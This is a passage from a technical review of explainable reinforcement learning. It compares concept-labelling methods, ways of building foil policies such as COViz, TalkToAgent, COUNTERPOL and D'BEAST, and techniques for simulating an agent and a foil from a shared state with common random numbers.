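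In these experiments, however, missed detections caused the problem. If a classifier misses a concept in a state where the action works, the system eliminates that concept, even if it is the right answer. With some of the less accurate classifiers, this left no candidates. The researchers switched to a version that lowers a concept's probability instead of eliminating it immediately. This version found the expected reason in every test, but its confidence was only about 50% for the three questions about the first screen, compared with 86% for the question about the other screen.

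The explanations seem to have been useful. In a separate test, people played a Sokoban variant in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. After a wrong move, 23 players saw the missing condition in words and 25 saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen that matter to an agent. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average, and the second in 134. The map highlighted the switch but didn't show what was wrong with it.

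In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) studied how few labels an agent needs. They used a *concept bottleneck*, a network that first predicts concepts and then chooses an action from those predictions alone. An earlier method for training such agents used 1 million to 15 million labelled states. LICORICE used 300 to 500 in three simple environments, 3,000 in the Atari game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong, and its agents still earned nearly the maximum reward.

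It needs fewer labels because it skips near-identical frames and requests labels for states on which several concept models disagree. It also spreads the requests over training, because a better policy reaches states that an untrained one never reaches. At ten seconds a state, a person would need 14 hours to label 5,000 states and about 21 years of full-time work to label 15 million. In the experiments, though, the "human" labels came from the games' source code or memory.

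### Concepts from language models

A language model can suggest the concepts, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can label images with them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get labels: measuring how well an image matches a phrase, running an object detector, and asking the model a yes-or-no question.

When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o label their environments, its error rate was 13% in DynamicObstacles, a small grid with moving obstacles, but 82% in Boxing and 87% in Pong. The Atari tasks were demanding because many concepts were coordinates with 160 or 210 possible values, and some of Pong's concepts required several frames. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a question such as "is the ball moving towards the player?" might have produced better labels.

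*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision-language models answer yes-or-no questions about whether predicates hold in an image. A conventional planner used the answers to choose actions. In a world of coloured blocks, the stronger models were nearly perfect on predicates such as "left of" and "on", and the systems completed 46% of tasks. In a simulated household, even the strongest models stayed below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable", and the systems completed only 5% of tasks.

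An episode could require 120 such judgments, and a single error could make the planner's representation of the world wrong. Even with 99% accuracy on each judgment, only 30% of such episodes would be free of errors. The models tested were mostly open models with up to 78 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 did little better overall than the older GPT-4.1, and showed the same gap between blocks and household tasks. In an explanation system, unlike in a planner, a wrong label doesn't disrupt the simulation, but it can still give the user a false reason.

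Labelling now takes much less work. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to choose skills such as "open the microwave" based on concepts in a camera image. A language model proposed the concepts, and people removed those that were vague, redundant or not visible, which left between 11 and 21 per task. GPT-5.1 then labelled one frame in every 50, and the other 49 received the same labels. Across four tasks, it labelled 180 of 9,000 frames. A small network learned to predict the concepts, so the robot didn't need GPT-5.1 while it worked.

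In three of the tasks, the robot completed an average of 85% to 95% of the sequence before its first wrong choice. In the fourth, making coffee, it completed 37%. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with image-phrase matching substantially worsened performance on all four. Wen and colleagues warn that the labels may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complex spatial relations.

### A causal graph instead of simulated paths

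Concepts alone don't show what leads to what. The 2018 method gets that information from t and the simulation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) instead has the designer draw a graph of which variables affect which others under each action. The system learns the size of each effect while the agent trains.

The main example is a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables, including the numbers of workers, barracks and destroyed enemy units. If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the system follows the arrows from both actions to the rewards and compares the two paths. It answers that more supply depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

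As a check, the researchers used the learned effects to predict the agent's next action. In StarCraft II, the predictions were right 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of model. The best model for each of four standard test environments had an accuracy between 70% and 86%, but the best model for BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, reached only 57%. The researchers attribute this to BipedalWalker's continuous actions, which their method can't handle accurately.

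The StarCraft II result is weaker evidence of scaling than it looks, because the full game has far more than four possible actions at each step. With nine variables and four actions, a designer already has 9 × 8 × 4 = 288 possible arrows to consider. With 100 variables and 20 actions, there would be 198,000. Most are easy to rule out, but only for someone who knows the game well enough. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that needing a ready-made graph is a weakness, though they argue that stating the direction of an effect is much easier than modelling the whole environment.

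In their study, 120 people watched the agent play and then predicted its actions. Those who saw the causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 8.5 for those who saw none. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points. The explanations didn't significantly increase trust.

### Whether hand-built concepts can scale

The accuracy figures in this table measure different things, so they can't rank the methods, but the table does show where the work lies.

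| Work | Environment | Concepts or variables | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedharan and colleagues | Two screens of Montezuma's Revenge | 10 per screen | Scripts; about 1,800 examples per concept | 99.72% accuracy |
| Sreedharan and colleagues | Two Sokoban variants | 18 and 32 | Scripts; about 216 and 178 positive examples per concept | 99.46% and 99.34% accuracy |
| Delfosse and colleagues | 44 Atari games | Object lists | Decoded game memory | F1 of 94% on seven games |
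| Ye and colleagues | Boxing | 8 | Game memory; 3,000 states | About 95% accuracy |
| Wen and colleagues | Robot arm, four tasks | 11 to 21 per task | GPT-5.1; 35 to 55 images per task | 37% to 95% of the sequence before an error |
| Madumal and colleagues | Reduced StarCraft II | 9 | Game variables and a hand-drawn graph | 91% to 95% of next actions predicted |

With the 2018 method, people can define concepts by hand even for an environment with as many states as an Atari game, because they write the rules for the whole environment rather than for each state. A rule for "skull to the left", for example, covers every state in which the relevant variables have the same meaning. A larger state space adds little work, though it makes it impossible to check every case.

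The work needed for each new environment is harder to avoid. OCAtari's developers had to work out the memory of each game separately, and Sreedharan and colleagues needed a new list for a second screen of the same game. New users may also bring new vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues propose shared databases of concepts for common tasks, which would spread this work over many users.

The usual reply to the objection is that designers often already have the variables. This is largely true in simulated environments, and most of the studies above relied on it. They therefore provide little evidence of how much work it takes to build a translation function without a simulator to supply the variables' values. The main exception is Wen and colleagues' robot, which used only a few labelled images. That result is encouraging, although each task had a fixed list of skills and took place in a controlled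 setting.

Even when the variables are available, the designer must choose which concepts to build from them. A StarCraft II interface can count units, but concepts such as "overextended" or "about to lose the centre" require a judgment about how those units relate. Players explain their decisions using such concepts, which are much harder to write as rules than "next to a trap".

### Whether the agent uses the concepts

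A translation function can be accurate even if its concepts play no part in the agent's decisions. For example, an agent might avoid a corridor because its floor is dark, while the corridor also contains traps. The explanation "On the other route, I would fall into a trap" correctly describes the consequences. But a user would probably take it as the agent's reason, and expect the agent to avoid traps on a light floor as well.

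One way to test whether a concept affects an agent's action is to change the concept and see whether the action changes. This is easy with a concept bottleneck. In DoorKey, where the agent has to unlock a door, Ye and colleagues found that changing only whether the door counted as open changed the agent's action. Wen and colleagues' robot once tried to open a microwave when it should have closed it, and raising the value of "bread inside microwave" corrected the choice.

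That example also shows that a concept's name can be misleading. The original value was 0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1, which most people would read as a weak yes. The robot's decision rule used a learned cutoff of 0.578, so the value counted as a no. In another task, the cutoff for "cabinet door open" was 0.29. An explanation that rounds these values to yes or no could contradict the decision it is meant to explain.

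Giving an agent objects instead of pixels doesn't guarantee that it will use them sensibly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents with object-based inputs on modified Atari games. The agents handled visual changes better than changes to how the game worked, where they still relied on shortcuts that had happened to succeed in training. In *CDE*, by Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), the agent learns to reconstruct concepts supplied by a vision-language model but doesn't take them as input. Errors in the labels therefore do less damage, but the agent's actions don't have to depend on the concepts.

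The 2018 method explains agents that have already finished training, so it can't rely on a bottleneck. A researcher could still edit the environment, for example by moving the trap out of the corridor, and check whether the agent changes its route. Without such a test, the explanation supports a claim about which route is better, but not about why the agent chose its route. Sreedharan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider claims about which option is better useful when people and agents plan together, but warn that mistaking them for claims about why the agent chose an option could lead people to trust the agent more than they should.

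## Ways to build a foil policy

A translation function can describe two routes, but the simulator still needs a foil policy to produce the second one. The 2018 method gets this policy by changing the agent's action values. Other researchers have forced a single action, written the alternative as code, trained a second policy or edited the agent's training data. These options don't all answer the same question, and they are listed roughly from least to most computation.

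### Forcing one action

COViz needs a trained agent, a simulator that can return to a saved state, and a rule for choosing the alternative action. It requires no training. In the algorithm of Amitai and colleagues, the agent plays through a simulation, and at every state the program does the following:

1. It looks up the agent's preferred action and the alternative.
2. It takes the alternative action, then follows the agent's own policy until this side run is k steps long.
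3. It stores the side run, reloads the saved state, and continues the main run with the preferred action.

The main run supplies the other half of each comparison, since it already contains what happened after the preferred action.

For their user studies, Amitai and colleagues set k to 7 and ran 200 simulations of each agent. They put the complexity at |t| × k for a run of |t| states. Training the agent took 2,000 simulations of at most 80 steps each, or at most 160,000 steps. If the 200 recorded runs also lasted 80 steps, the main runs took 16,000 steps and the side runs another 112,000. Preparing an alternative for every state could therefore take 70% as many simulator steps as training did, though without updating a neural network.

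All of this happens once, before anyone asks a question. A system that waited for the question would need only 14 steps, seven for each side. Preparing everything in advance makes more sense if the program also has to find the interesting states. COViz does this by comparing the states in which the two runs end:

importance = |V(last state of the agent's run) − V(last state of the side run)|

V is the agent's estimate of the reward it will collect from a state onwards. Participants in the studies saw the four highest-ranked pairs of runs for each agent. Because the ranking relies on the agent's estimates, it could miss a danger that the agent never learned to recognize.

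*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) describes an earlier version of the tool, called "contrastive highlights", which always used the second-best action as the foil. COViz made the foil a setting, so a developer can select the worst action instead or let the user pick one. This makes it possible to answer "why didn't you brake just now?" if braking for one moment makes a difference.

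Forcing a single action often doesn't make the agent's run much different. Amitai and colleagues first looked for important decisions by selecting the states with the largest gaps between action values, but in those states the agent had such a strong incentive to undo the forced action that the two runs were almost identical. They expect the problem to be worse with continuous actions, where a single deviation is more likely to be negligible or easy to reverse, and suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions.

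Kim and colleagues do something close to this in TalkToAgent. In the water-tank problem, a user can ask what would happen if the two pumps ran at 2.5 and 7.5 volts for 200 seconds, and the simulation holds those voltages for the whole interval. In their example, one tank overshot its target level and the other fell short. Holding an action prevents the agent from undoing it immediately, but a fixed action can't respond to anything that happens meanwhile. This matters little for ten steps of pumping water, but a car that held its steering angle for ten steps might leave the road. The explanation would then show the danger of not adjusting the steering instead of the danger of the route the user asked about.

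### Adding a bonus to the action values

The 2018 method can respond to events because its foil is a full policy, but it requires training the bonus Q_I. The bonus suits an agent that computes one value per action and picks the highest. For example, the highway agent in COViz chooses among five actions, so a foil policy only has to add a bonus to each action's value and compare the five totals.

Unlike the translation functions, the bonus doesn't suit every training algorithm, because many modern agents don't choose actions by comparing values. Training a *policy-gradient* agent, for example, adjusts its action probabilities directly, and the agent may never learn action values. Many such agents do learn the value of each state, but this doesn't rank the actions available in it. A developer could instead add a bonus to the scores from which the network calculates its probabilities. If an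 agent goes up 90% of the time and right 10%, adding 3 to the score for right would raise its probability to about 69%. But van der Waa and colleagues wanted the foil policy to be free to deviate for more reward, and it would lose that freedom because these scores don't measure future reward.

With continuous actions, it is hard to find the best action after adding the bonus. The agent typically has one network that estimates the value of any proposed action and another that chooses the action. Adding Q_I to the first network's estimates has no effect on the second network until it is retrained. The bonus also has to cover a range of actions. If only a steering angle of exactly 10 degrees earned the bonus, a learner would almost never find it.

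Even an Atari agent that does compare action values would need a separate neural network for Q_I, because a table can't hold a value for every screen. The weight in the reward formula depends on the state in which the user asked the question, so asking the same question ten seconds later would require training Q_I again. The foil policy also leads the agent to screens it rarely saw in training, where its original action values are least reliable.

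The weight is harder still to adapt, because it needs a distance between states. For images, the number of pixels that differ is the obvious equivalent of the number of tiles, but it has little to do with how far the game has progressed. If a ball four pixels wide and four pixels high moves across a plain background until it no longer overlaps its old position, 32 pixels change, about 0.1% of an Atari screen. The number is the same whether the ball moves five pixels or a hundred. In a game with a detailed scrolling background, a single step can change most of the screen. The same width σ could therefore make the bonus last indefinitely in one game and disappear after one step in another.

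A developer could instead measure the distance between object positions, using a tool such as OCAtari, or count the steps since the question. Counting steps is easier and fits the rule that ties σ to the length of the simulation. But the foil policy can then behave differently in the same state at different times, so its input has to include the step count.

Adding Q_t and Q_I is also flawed in itself, even on a grid. Suppose Q_t(Right) is 5 because the agent expects to go right once, turn back and still reach the goal, while Q_I(Right) is 4 because it includes bonuses for continuing to the right. Their sum is 9, but no single run can turn back immediately and also keep going. Each value is based on a different future, so the total can exceed what any policy could achieve. A developer can avoid this error by training one set of values on the combined reward, but that amounts to training a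 new policy. The error also matters less if Q_I covers only the next step, but then the foil policy can't plan ahead to perform more of the user's actions.

### Writing the foil as code

Some foil policies are easier to write as code than to train. For example, a few lines of code can fully describe the on-off controller in TalkToAgent's tank problem. Having a language model write the code requires no training or action values, and apart from the simulation, most of the computation is in the calls to the language model.

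The system divides the work among five roles, all played by GPT-4.1 by default. A coordinator reads the question and picks a tool. For questions that need a new policy, a coder writes the program, an evaluator checks whether its behaviour matches the request, and a debugger suggests corrections. An explainer then describes the resulting plots. The generated code can call the agent's own policy, so a user can also request a hybrid policy, for example one that sets pump 2 to a fixed voltage when tank 4 is nearly full and leaves everything else to the agent.

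Users don't always have an exact rule in mind, so TalkToAgent also accepts requests for "more conservative" or "more aggressive" behaviour. It translates these words into a smoothing factor α and adjusts the agent's original actions:

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

Suppose a pump is at 2 volts and the agent raises it to 8. With α = 0.3, the conservative version goes to 3.8 volts, then 5.06, and keeps approaching 8. With α = 1.5, the aggressive version jumps to 11 volts, which is above the pump's limit of 10. The formula uses the actions from the original run, so it produces a new fixed sequence of actions rather than a new policy, and that sequence doesn't compensate if the slower pump leaves a tank too low. "Conservative" here only means that the voltage changes gradually, whereas a plant operator might use it to mean keeping the tanks well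 away from overflowing.

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator ten times on 90 questions, 50 about alternatives and the rest about which variables influenced the agent or what it expected to happen. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time when the prompt included examples and 96.6% when it didn't. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one of the tools could handle, so some were probably harmless. GPT-4.1 also extracted the details of the request, including suitable values of α, correctly every time.

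The code-writing test was smaller. It used ten requests for new policies, repeated seven times, and a run failed if the system had not produced a valid program after ten attempts. The debugger substantially reduced the failures and the number of attempts. Without it, the coder often repeated the same mistake, most commonly giving an array the wrong shape.

Code that runs can still implement the wrong policy. The evaluator caught some of these errors, including a program that failed to keep a pump at its maximum whenever the water was low. But the evaluator is a language model, and if it missed a mistake, the run counted as a success. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and current ones write far longer programs, so crashes are probably no longer the main concern. Checking automatically whether a program does what the user meant is harder than detecting a crash.

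In their on-off example, the user's rule set pump 1 to 8 volts or 1 volt according to the error in tank 1, and pump 2 according to the error in tank 2. Tank 1 dropped well below its target and tank 2 overshot, which the generated explanation attributes to the abrupt switching. However, a separate analysis of the agent, at a moment within the same interval, found that its voltage for pump 1 depended mostly on the error in tank 2, and its voltage for pump 2 on the error in tank 1. The foil therefore differed from the agent both in switching abruptly and in matching the pumps to different tanks, and either difference could explain the poor result. An on-off controller with the tanks swapped would be a fairer test of switching.

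The coder accepts only simple rules and rejects requests for more advanced controllers, such as those that plan ahead with a model of the tanks. Its rules also depend on variables that describe the system's state. The tank system supplies these, but in an Atari game, a program for "go right until you reach a wall" would first need a way to detect the wall. Writing the foil as code therefore avoids training Q_I but still requires a translation function.

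### Training a second policy

Other alternatives are hard to write as rules. Few people could write a program for a two-legged robot that walks slightly better than the current one. COUNTERPOL, the method in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, trains such a policy by starting from a copy of the agent and minimizing

|J(π) − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the new policy's average return, and R_target is the return the user wants. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from those of the original policy π₀. The constant k (unrelated to the horizon in COViz) sets how strongly the method penalizes that difference.

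At each training step, COUNTERPOL runs several episodes with the new policy and estimates its average return. If the estimate is close enough to the target, training stops. Otherwise, the method adjusts the policy and repeats. The penalty can hold the policy too close to the original to reach the target, so after every ten adjustments the method replaces π₀ with the current policy and measures differences from there. This helps it reach distant targets, but it weakens the claim that the final policy is a minimal change, because after hundreds of replacements the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original agent.

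The experiments covered Acrobot, Pendulum and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, as well as LunarLander and the two-legged BipedalWalker. The walker shows most clearly what a user can learn. The original agent knelt on its right leg and stepped with its left. A higher target return made the walker faster and more upright, while a lower one made it kneel more, drag itself along and sometimes fall.

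For most environments, each adjustment used ten new episodes, so ten adjustments used 100. This table gives the average number of replacements of π₀ in CartPole, where each step with the pole upright earns one point and 500 is the maximum:

| Original return | Target of 50 | Target of 250 | Target of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235.6 | 278 | 10 | 303 |
| 368.2 | 108 | 1,340 | 69 |
| 500.0 | 833 | 721 | 557 |

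The case that needs the most computation comes to 134,000 episodes. If each episode lasted 250 to 370 steps, one foil policy would take 33 to 50 million simulator steps, hundreds of times as many as COViz needs to prepare an alternative for each of 16,000 states. Even moving from 235.6 to 250 took about 1,000 episodes.

The table only partly supports the paper's claim that targets closer to the original return need fewer updates. Starting from a return of 368.2, reaching 250 took over 12 times as many updates as reaching 50. In Acrobot, the weakest agent reached the most distant target with the fewest updates. One possible reason is that the policy overshoots an intermediate target and has to come back. A developer therefore can't reliably predict how many updates a foil policy will need from the size of the requested change.

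According to the paper, the training method uses data inefficiently, and reusing episodes from earlier policies could help. In BipedalWalker, training used only two episodes per adjustment, which saves time but makes the estimated return noisy, so two lucky runs could end training. The penalty weight k also needs tuning and ranged from 1 to 100,000 across the five environments. Rachum and colleagues add that several policies may be equally close to the original, in which case the explanation depends on which one the training finds.

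The paper also proves that when the target is the highest possible return, COUNTERPOL is equivalent to a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update changes the policy. Producing a foil much better than the agent can therefore be as hard as producing a better agent.

COUNTERPOL is designed for agents that choose actions randomly, so it doesn't suit every agent. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the TD3 algorithm to train a deterministic policy. The policy receives the environment's usual reward, minus a penalty at the end of each run for how much its actions differ from those in an observed run. In one example, the method looks for insulin doses that would have controlled a diabetes patient's blood sugar better over an hour. The new doses raised the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. They differed from the original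 doses by 1.13 in total, equivalent to changing each of 20 doses by about 6%.

That figure comes from dividing each change by the size of the original action, which makes sense for doses but less so for steering, where zero means straight ahead. With a constant of 0.01 to prevent division by zero, turning the wheel from 0 to 0.1 counts as a change of 10, while turning it from 1 to 1.1 counts as about 0.1. A foil for a driving agent would therefore avoid leaving a straight line, even slightly.

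The method lets a developer require a fixed rule in certain states, such as injecting 0.03 units of insulin whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and train the policy for all other states. The fixed rule could be the alternative the user is asking about. Training would then find good actions for the other states, which gives the alternative a fairer chance than an untuned program would. However, training starts from random networks, so a poor result may reflect too little training rather than a bad alternative.

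Both methods aim for a level of reward, whereas people usually ask about behaviour. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return in COUNTERPOL with a *behaviour measure* m(π), a number that shows how strongly a policy exhibits some behaviour:

|m(π) − m*| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The target m* is the desired strength. For tailgating, the measure could be the probability that the agent doesn't slow down, averaged over a fixed set of situations in which it is close to the car in front. For the grid question, it could be the probability of going right where there is no wall and up where there is one. Because the measure depends only on the policy's action probabilities in those situations, training wouldn't require new episodes. That would remove the part of COUNTERPOL that takes the most computation and suit policy-gradient agents, for which the 2018 bonus doesn't work.

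They haven't implemented this version, and choosing the situations could be difficult. One driver may begin to overtake 20 metres behind a car and another at 10 metres, so a measure based on the first distance could miss the second. Overtaking also requires several actions in the right order. A policy that behaves as requested in the chosen situations may still do something else in the ones it reaches during the simulation. The developer would have to run the policy to find out, but one check takes far fewer steps than thousands of training episodes.

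### Editing the training record

A foil policy can also come from the agent's past. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, ask what a driving agent would do if it hadn't learned from its mistakes. They record every update from a stage of training and then replay the updates in order, starting from the same table of action values. Replaying all of them reproduces the trained agent exactly. They call this version FULL and compare it with two others:

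- SKIP leaves out every update from a "bad experience", such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps those updates but removes the penalty for the event.

The agent drives in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. Every 0.2 seconds, it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals, based on seven features such as its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to an object. Each feature has a limited number of settings, so a table can hold all the action values. Training has six stages, ending with a 232-metre loop that includes four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The researchers tested each version from 40 starting positions that they hadn't used in training:

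| Stage | FULL reached the goal | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, both edited versions failed every time. In three of the easier stages, the edits made almost no difference. NEUTRALIZE did worse than SKIP on the loop and in the pedestrian stage, probably because an unpenalized mistake can look like a success. The agent still earns reward for the distance it covered before leaving the road, and the record contains no penalty to discourage it from leaving the road again.

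The drop from 33 to 0 doesn't prove that bad experiences are uniquely important. They made up 22% of the updates in the final stage, and removing the same number of ordinary updates might also have damaged the policy. Irfan and colleagues didn't run that comparison, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Their explanations of individual decisions are more precise. Within the last two seconds before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed, they found the last decision at which FULL would have acted differently. They used FULL's action as the fact and the failing policy's action as the foil, then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralization changed FULL's action.

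Combining duplicates left 47 such decisions. The search changed FULL's choice in all of them and produced the foil in 46. For 25 decisions, removing a single experience was enough. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice. Removing ordinary experiences that involved the foil action in the same state changed 6 of the 26 decisions that had any.

In one case, FULL steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. The explanation was that in episode 435, driving straight on from the same state had taken the car off the road. Because of that experience, FULL preferred steering left by 6.14 points. Removing the penalty reduced the margin to 0.48, so FULL would still have steered left. Removing the whole experience reversed the preference, and driving straight on led by 1.49. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the experience's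 effect.

The 2018 method simulates a foil to show what would follow from another choice, while an edited record shows which experiences led the agent to its choice. The edited record comes closer to Lipton's difference condition, because the road departure is part of the history behind the fact and absent from the history behind the foil. A developer could use it to learn why an agent avoids a junction. It is less useful to someone who asks what would happen if the agent went right until it hit a wall, because no one knows in advance which experiences to delete to produce that behaviour. Irfan and colleagues note that a developer can choose the foil action for a single decision, but SKIP and NEUTRALIZE supplied all the foils in their tests.

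The results are also limited because the researchers trained each stage only once. In the final stage, many decisions were nearly tied, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two highest action values, so removing one experience could easily change the decision. In 5 of the 47 explained decisions, the agent had never updated the value of the action it chose, and 4 were exact ties that it settled by a fixed order of actions. FULL also rarely visited the states where the explained decisions occurred, because they were on the failing policy's route. In nine cases, the researchers let FULL take over at the explained decision. It reached the goal in three of them, but in none without the explaining experiences.

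For a table, replaying a record takes little computation, even though the final stage alone has 344,627 updates and each group of experiences requires a new replay. With neural networks, this method takes the most computation of the five. Changing one early update alters the network's later estimates in many states, so an exact replay would have to repeat the training calculations for every group. Irfan and colleagues expect that neural network agents will need estimates of each experience's influence, with separate tests of the accuracy of those estimates.

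Even an exact replay differs from real retraining, because an agent that had never left the road would have explored other places. Retraining under a different reward lets exploration change, but it takes a complete training run for each alternative reward. Irfan and colleagues attribute this approach to Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2023).

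## Simulating the agent and the foil from the same state

Once both policies exist, a program can run them from the state in which the user asked the question:

1. Save the state of the simulator and of anything else that affects what happens next.
2. Run the agent's policy for n steps and record the result.
3. Restore the saved state.
4. Run the foil policy for n steps and record the result.

Any difference between the two records should then come from the policies, but only if the program restores everything that affects the runs and both runs use the same random draws.

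### What to save

Many researchers in continuous control use the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its *Simulation* page lists several things to save besides positions and velocities: the activation of simulated muscles, stored control signals and sensor readings, the time, the state of any plugins, and forces that the user has applied. It also lists the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver uses as its first guess. A different guess barely changes the next step, but small differences grow exponentially in many physical systems, so the two runs can soon be far apart.

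A developer can copy the full simulation state with one command. The *Restoring the MuJoCo State* page for MagBotSim, a simulator of magnetic robots, has an example that saves this state and restores it later. One suggested use is to compare planning algorithms from the same starting configuration, which is almost the same task as comparing an agent with a foil.

Saving can itself introduce a small error. The *Checkpoints* page for Genesis, another physics simulator, warns that 32-bit numbers may lose about 0.000002 in accuracy between saving and loading. If differences doubled every ten steps, that error would grow to 0.02 in about 133 steps. Loading the saved file before both runs, instead of letting the agent's run continue from the original state, ensures that both start with the same rounding error.

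Atari games have different hidden variables, including the last action the emulator executed. The emulator uses sticky actions by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, so it sometimes repeats that action instead of taking the new one. If a program doesn't restore the last action, the foil's run could begin by repeating the final move of the agent's run. Atari agents also usually receive the last four frames as input, so the program has to save those frames and any internal memory the agent has.

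Comparing an agent with a foil requires the same random events in both runs, so the developer has to save the random number generator's state along with the environment's, or reset the generator to the same seed before each run. According to JuliaHub's documentation of the Atari emulator, the cloneState command leaves out the generator's state, which makes the copy suitable for planning because a planner shouldn't be able to exploit random events that haven't happened yet.

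Even a fixed seed may not control every source of randomness. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes a game that drew random numbers from uninitialized memory on its cartridge. The emulator filled this memory based on the clock rather than the seed, so the game looked different on every run. The differences were visible only on the screen, so checks of the console's main memory missed them.

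Using the agent's own policy as the foil is a good way to find such omissions. The two records should be identical, and any difference means the program has failed to restore something. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe a similar test for simulated epidemics, where adding a placebo vaccine shouldn't change who becomes infected. They note that passing the test doesn't guarantee that the simulation is correct.

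### When the simulator can't go back

A simulator without a restore command can often replay the run from the beginning, with the same seed and actions. This can take tens of thousands of updates, as in the StarCraft II example. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, avoids this by copying the recorded history into each new branch. In one example, two branches copy steps 0 to 4 and compute only steps 5 to 8. This works if the record contains everything that later steps depend on.

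Developers can't return a physical system to exactly the same state. They can put a robot arm and its objects back in roughly the same positions, but small differences remain, so a fair comparison needs several attempts with each policy. A situation in real traffic can't be repeated at all. Developers can reconstruct it in a simulator, but the car's sensors may have missed something important, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

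In that case it helps to simulate the agent's run as well, even though the real run was recorded. If the simulated car brakes where the real car didn't, the reconstruction is wrong somewhere, and the foil's run is probably unreliable too. If the simulated and real runs match, that is weaker evidence that the foil's run is reliable, because the foil may go to parts of the scene that the real car never reached.

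### Sharing the random draws

Suppose a driving simulator generates random traffic. If the agent gets an empty road and the foil gets a traffic jam, the developer can learn little about the policies from their arrival times. The developer can average over many runs or give both policies the same traffic. Statisticians call the second approach *common random numbers*.

The benefit follows from a standard formula. If X is the return of the agent's run and Y is the return of the foil's run, then

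Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

If both returns have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Independent runs have zero correlation, so the variance is 2σ². A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.2σ², so the comparison needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. For example, if each return has a standard deviation of 10 and the developer wants a standard error of 1, independent runs require 200 pairs, and shared draws with a correlation of 0.9 require 20.

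The saving is smaller if one policy's returns vary much more than the other's. Suppose the agent's return has a standard deviation of 2, while the foil's has a standard deviation of 10 because the foil sometimes crashes. With the same correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference falls from 104 to 68, which saves only about a third of the runs.

Reinforcement learning researchers already use this technique in training. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) includes a method called "vine" that starts several runs from one state and gives them the same random numbers. This greatly reduces the variance of the differences between action values. The method requires a system that can return to any chosen state.

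Using the same seed doesn't always give the agent and the foil the same random events, because many simulators draw all their random numbers from a single sequence. If the foil's car overtakes, the simulator may need one extra number to decide whether another driver brakes. Every later event then receives a different number from the one it had in the agent's run. A number that set a pedestrian's speed in the agent's run might determine the colour of a traffic light in the foil's.

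In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) report that paired disease simulations quickly lose their covariance after the first such difference. They gave each type of decision its own random sequence, reset the sequences at every time step, and assigned each simulated person a fixed position in them. In some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

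Buffalo and colleagues calculate each random number directly from the seed and the identity of the event:

U = g(seed, event)

In the driving example, "car 12 considers changing lanes at step 40" would get the same random number in both runs, whatever had happened before. Buffalo and colleagues point out that a single shared sequence still gives correct averages for each scenario. However, misalignment between the runs makes the comparison noisier, and a developer can't treat any one pair of runs as the same world with a different choice.

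Sticky actions are an easier case, because the emulator can make one random draw per frame whatever the policy does. With the same seed, repeats occur on the same frames in both runs, though the repeated actions may differ. If the agent chooses actions randomly, its policy should use a separate sequence of random numbers so that its draws don't affect the environment's.

### When the paths diverge

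Perfectly matched random numbers become less useful as the two runs diverge. Once the foil's car has turned into another street, the pedestrians on the original street no longer affect it. The random numbers still match, but they control events that affect only one of the two runs.

Suppose rewards have the same variance at every step, rewards at different steps are independent, and the correlation between the two runs starts at 1 and falls by a fifth at each step. Over six steps, sharing the draws removes about 61% of the variance. Over 78 steps, the horizon in the earlier example with a large σ, it removes only 6%. A comparison over a long horizon therefore needs almost as many runs as with independent draws.

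Sharing random draws between the two simulations can also increase the variance of the estimated difference. If one draw decides whether traffic goes to the agent's route or the foil's, a draw that helps one policy hurts the other, so their results have negative covariance. A developer can check for this by running a few dozen pairs of simulations and measuring the correlation between their results.

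### How fast simulators run

Simulator speed matters when a comparison needs many pairs. Modern simulators run many copies of a game in parallel, and their *throughput* is the combined rate of steps across all copies.

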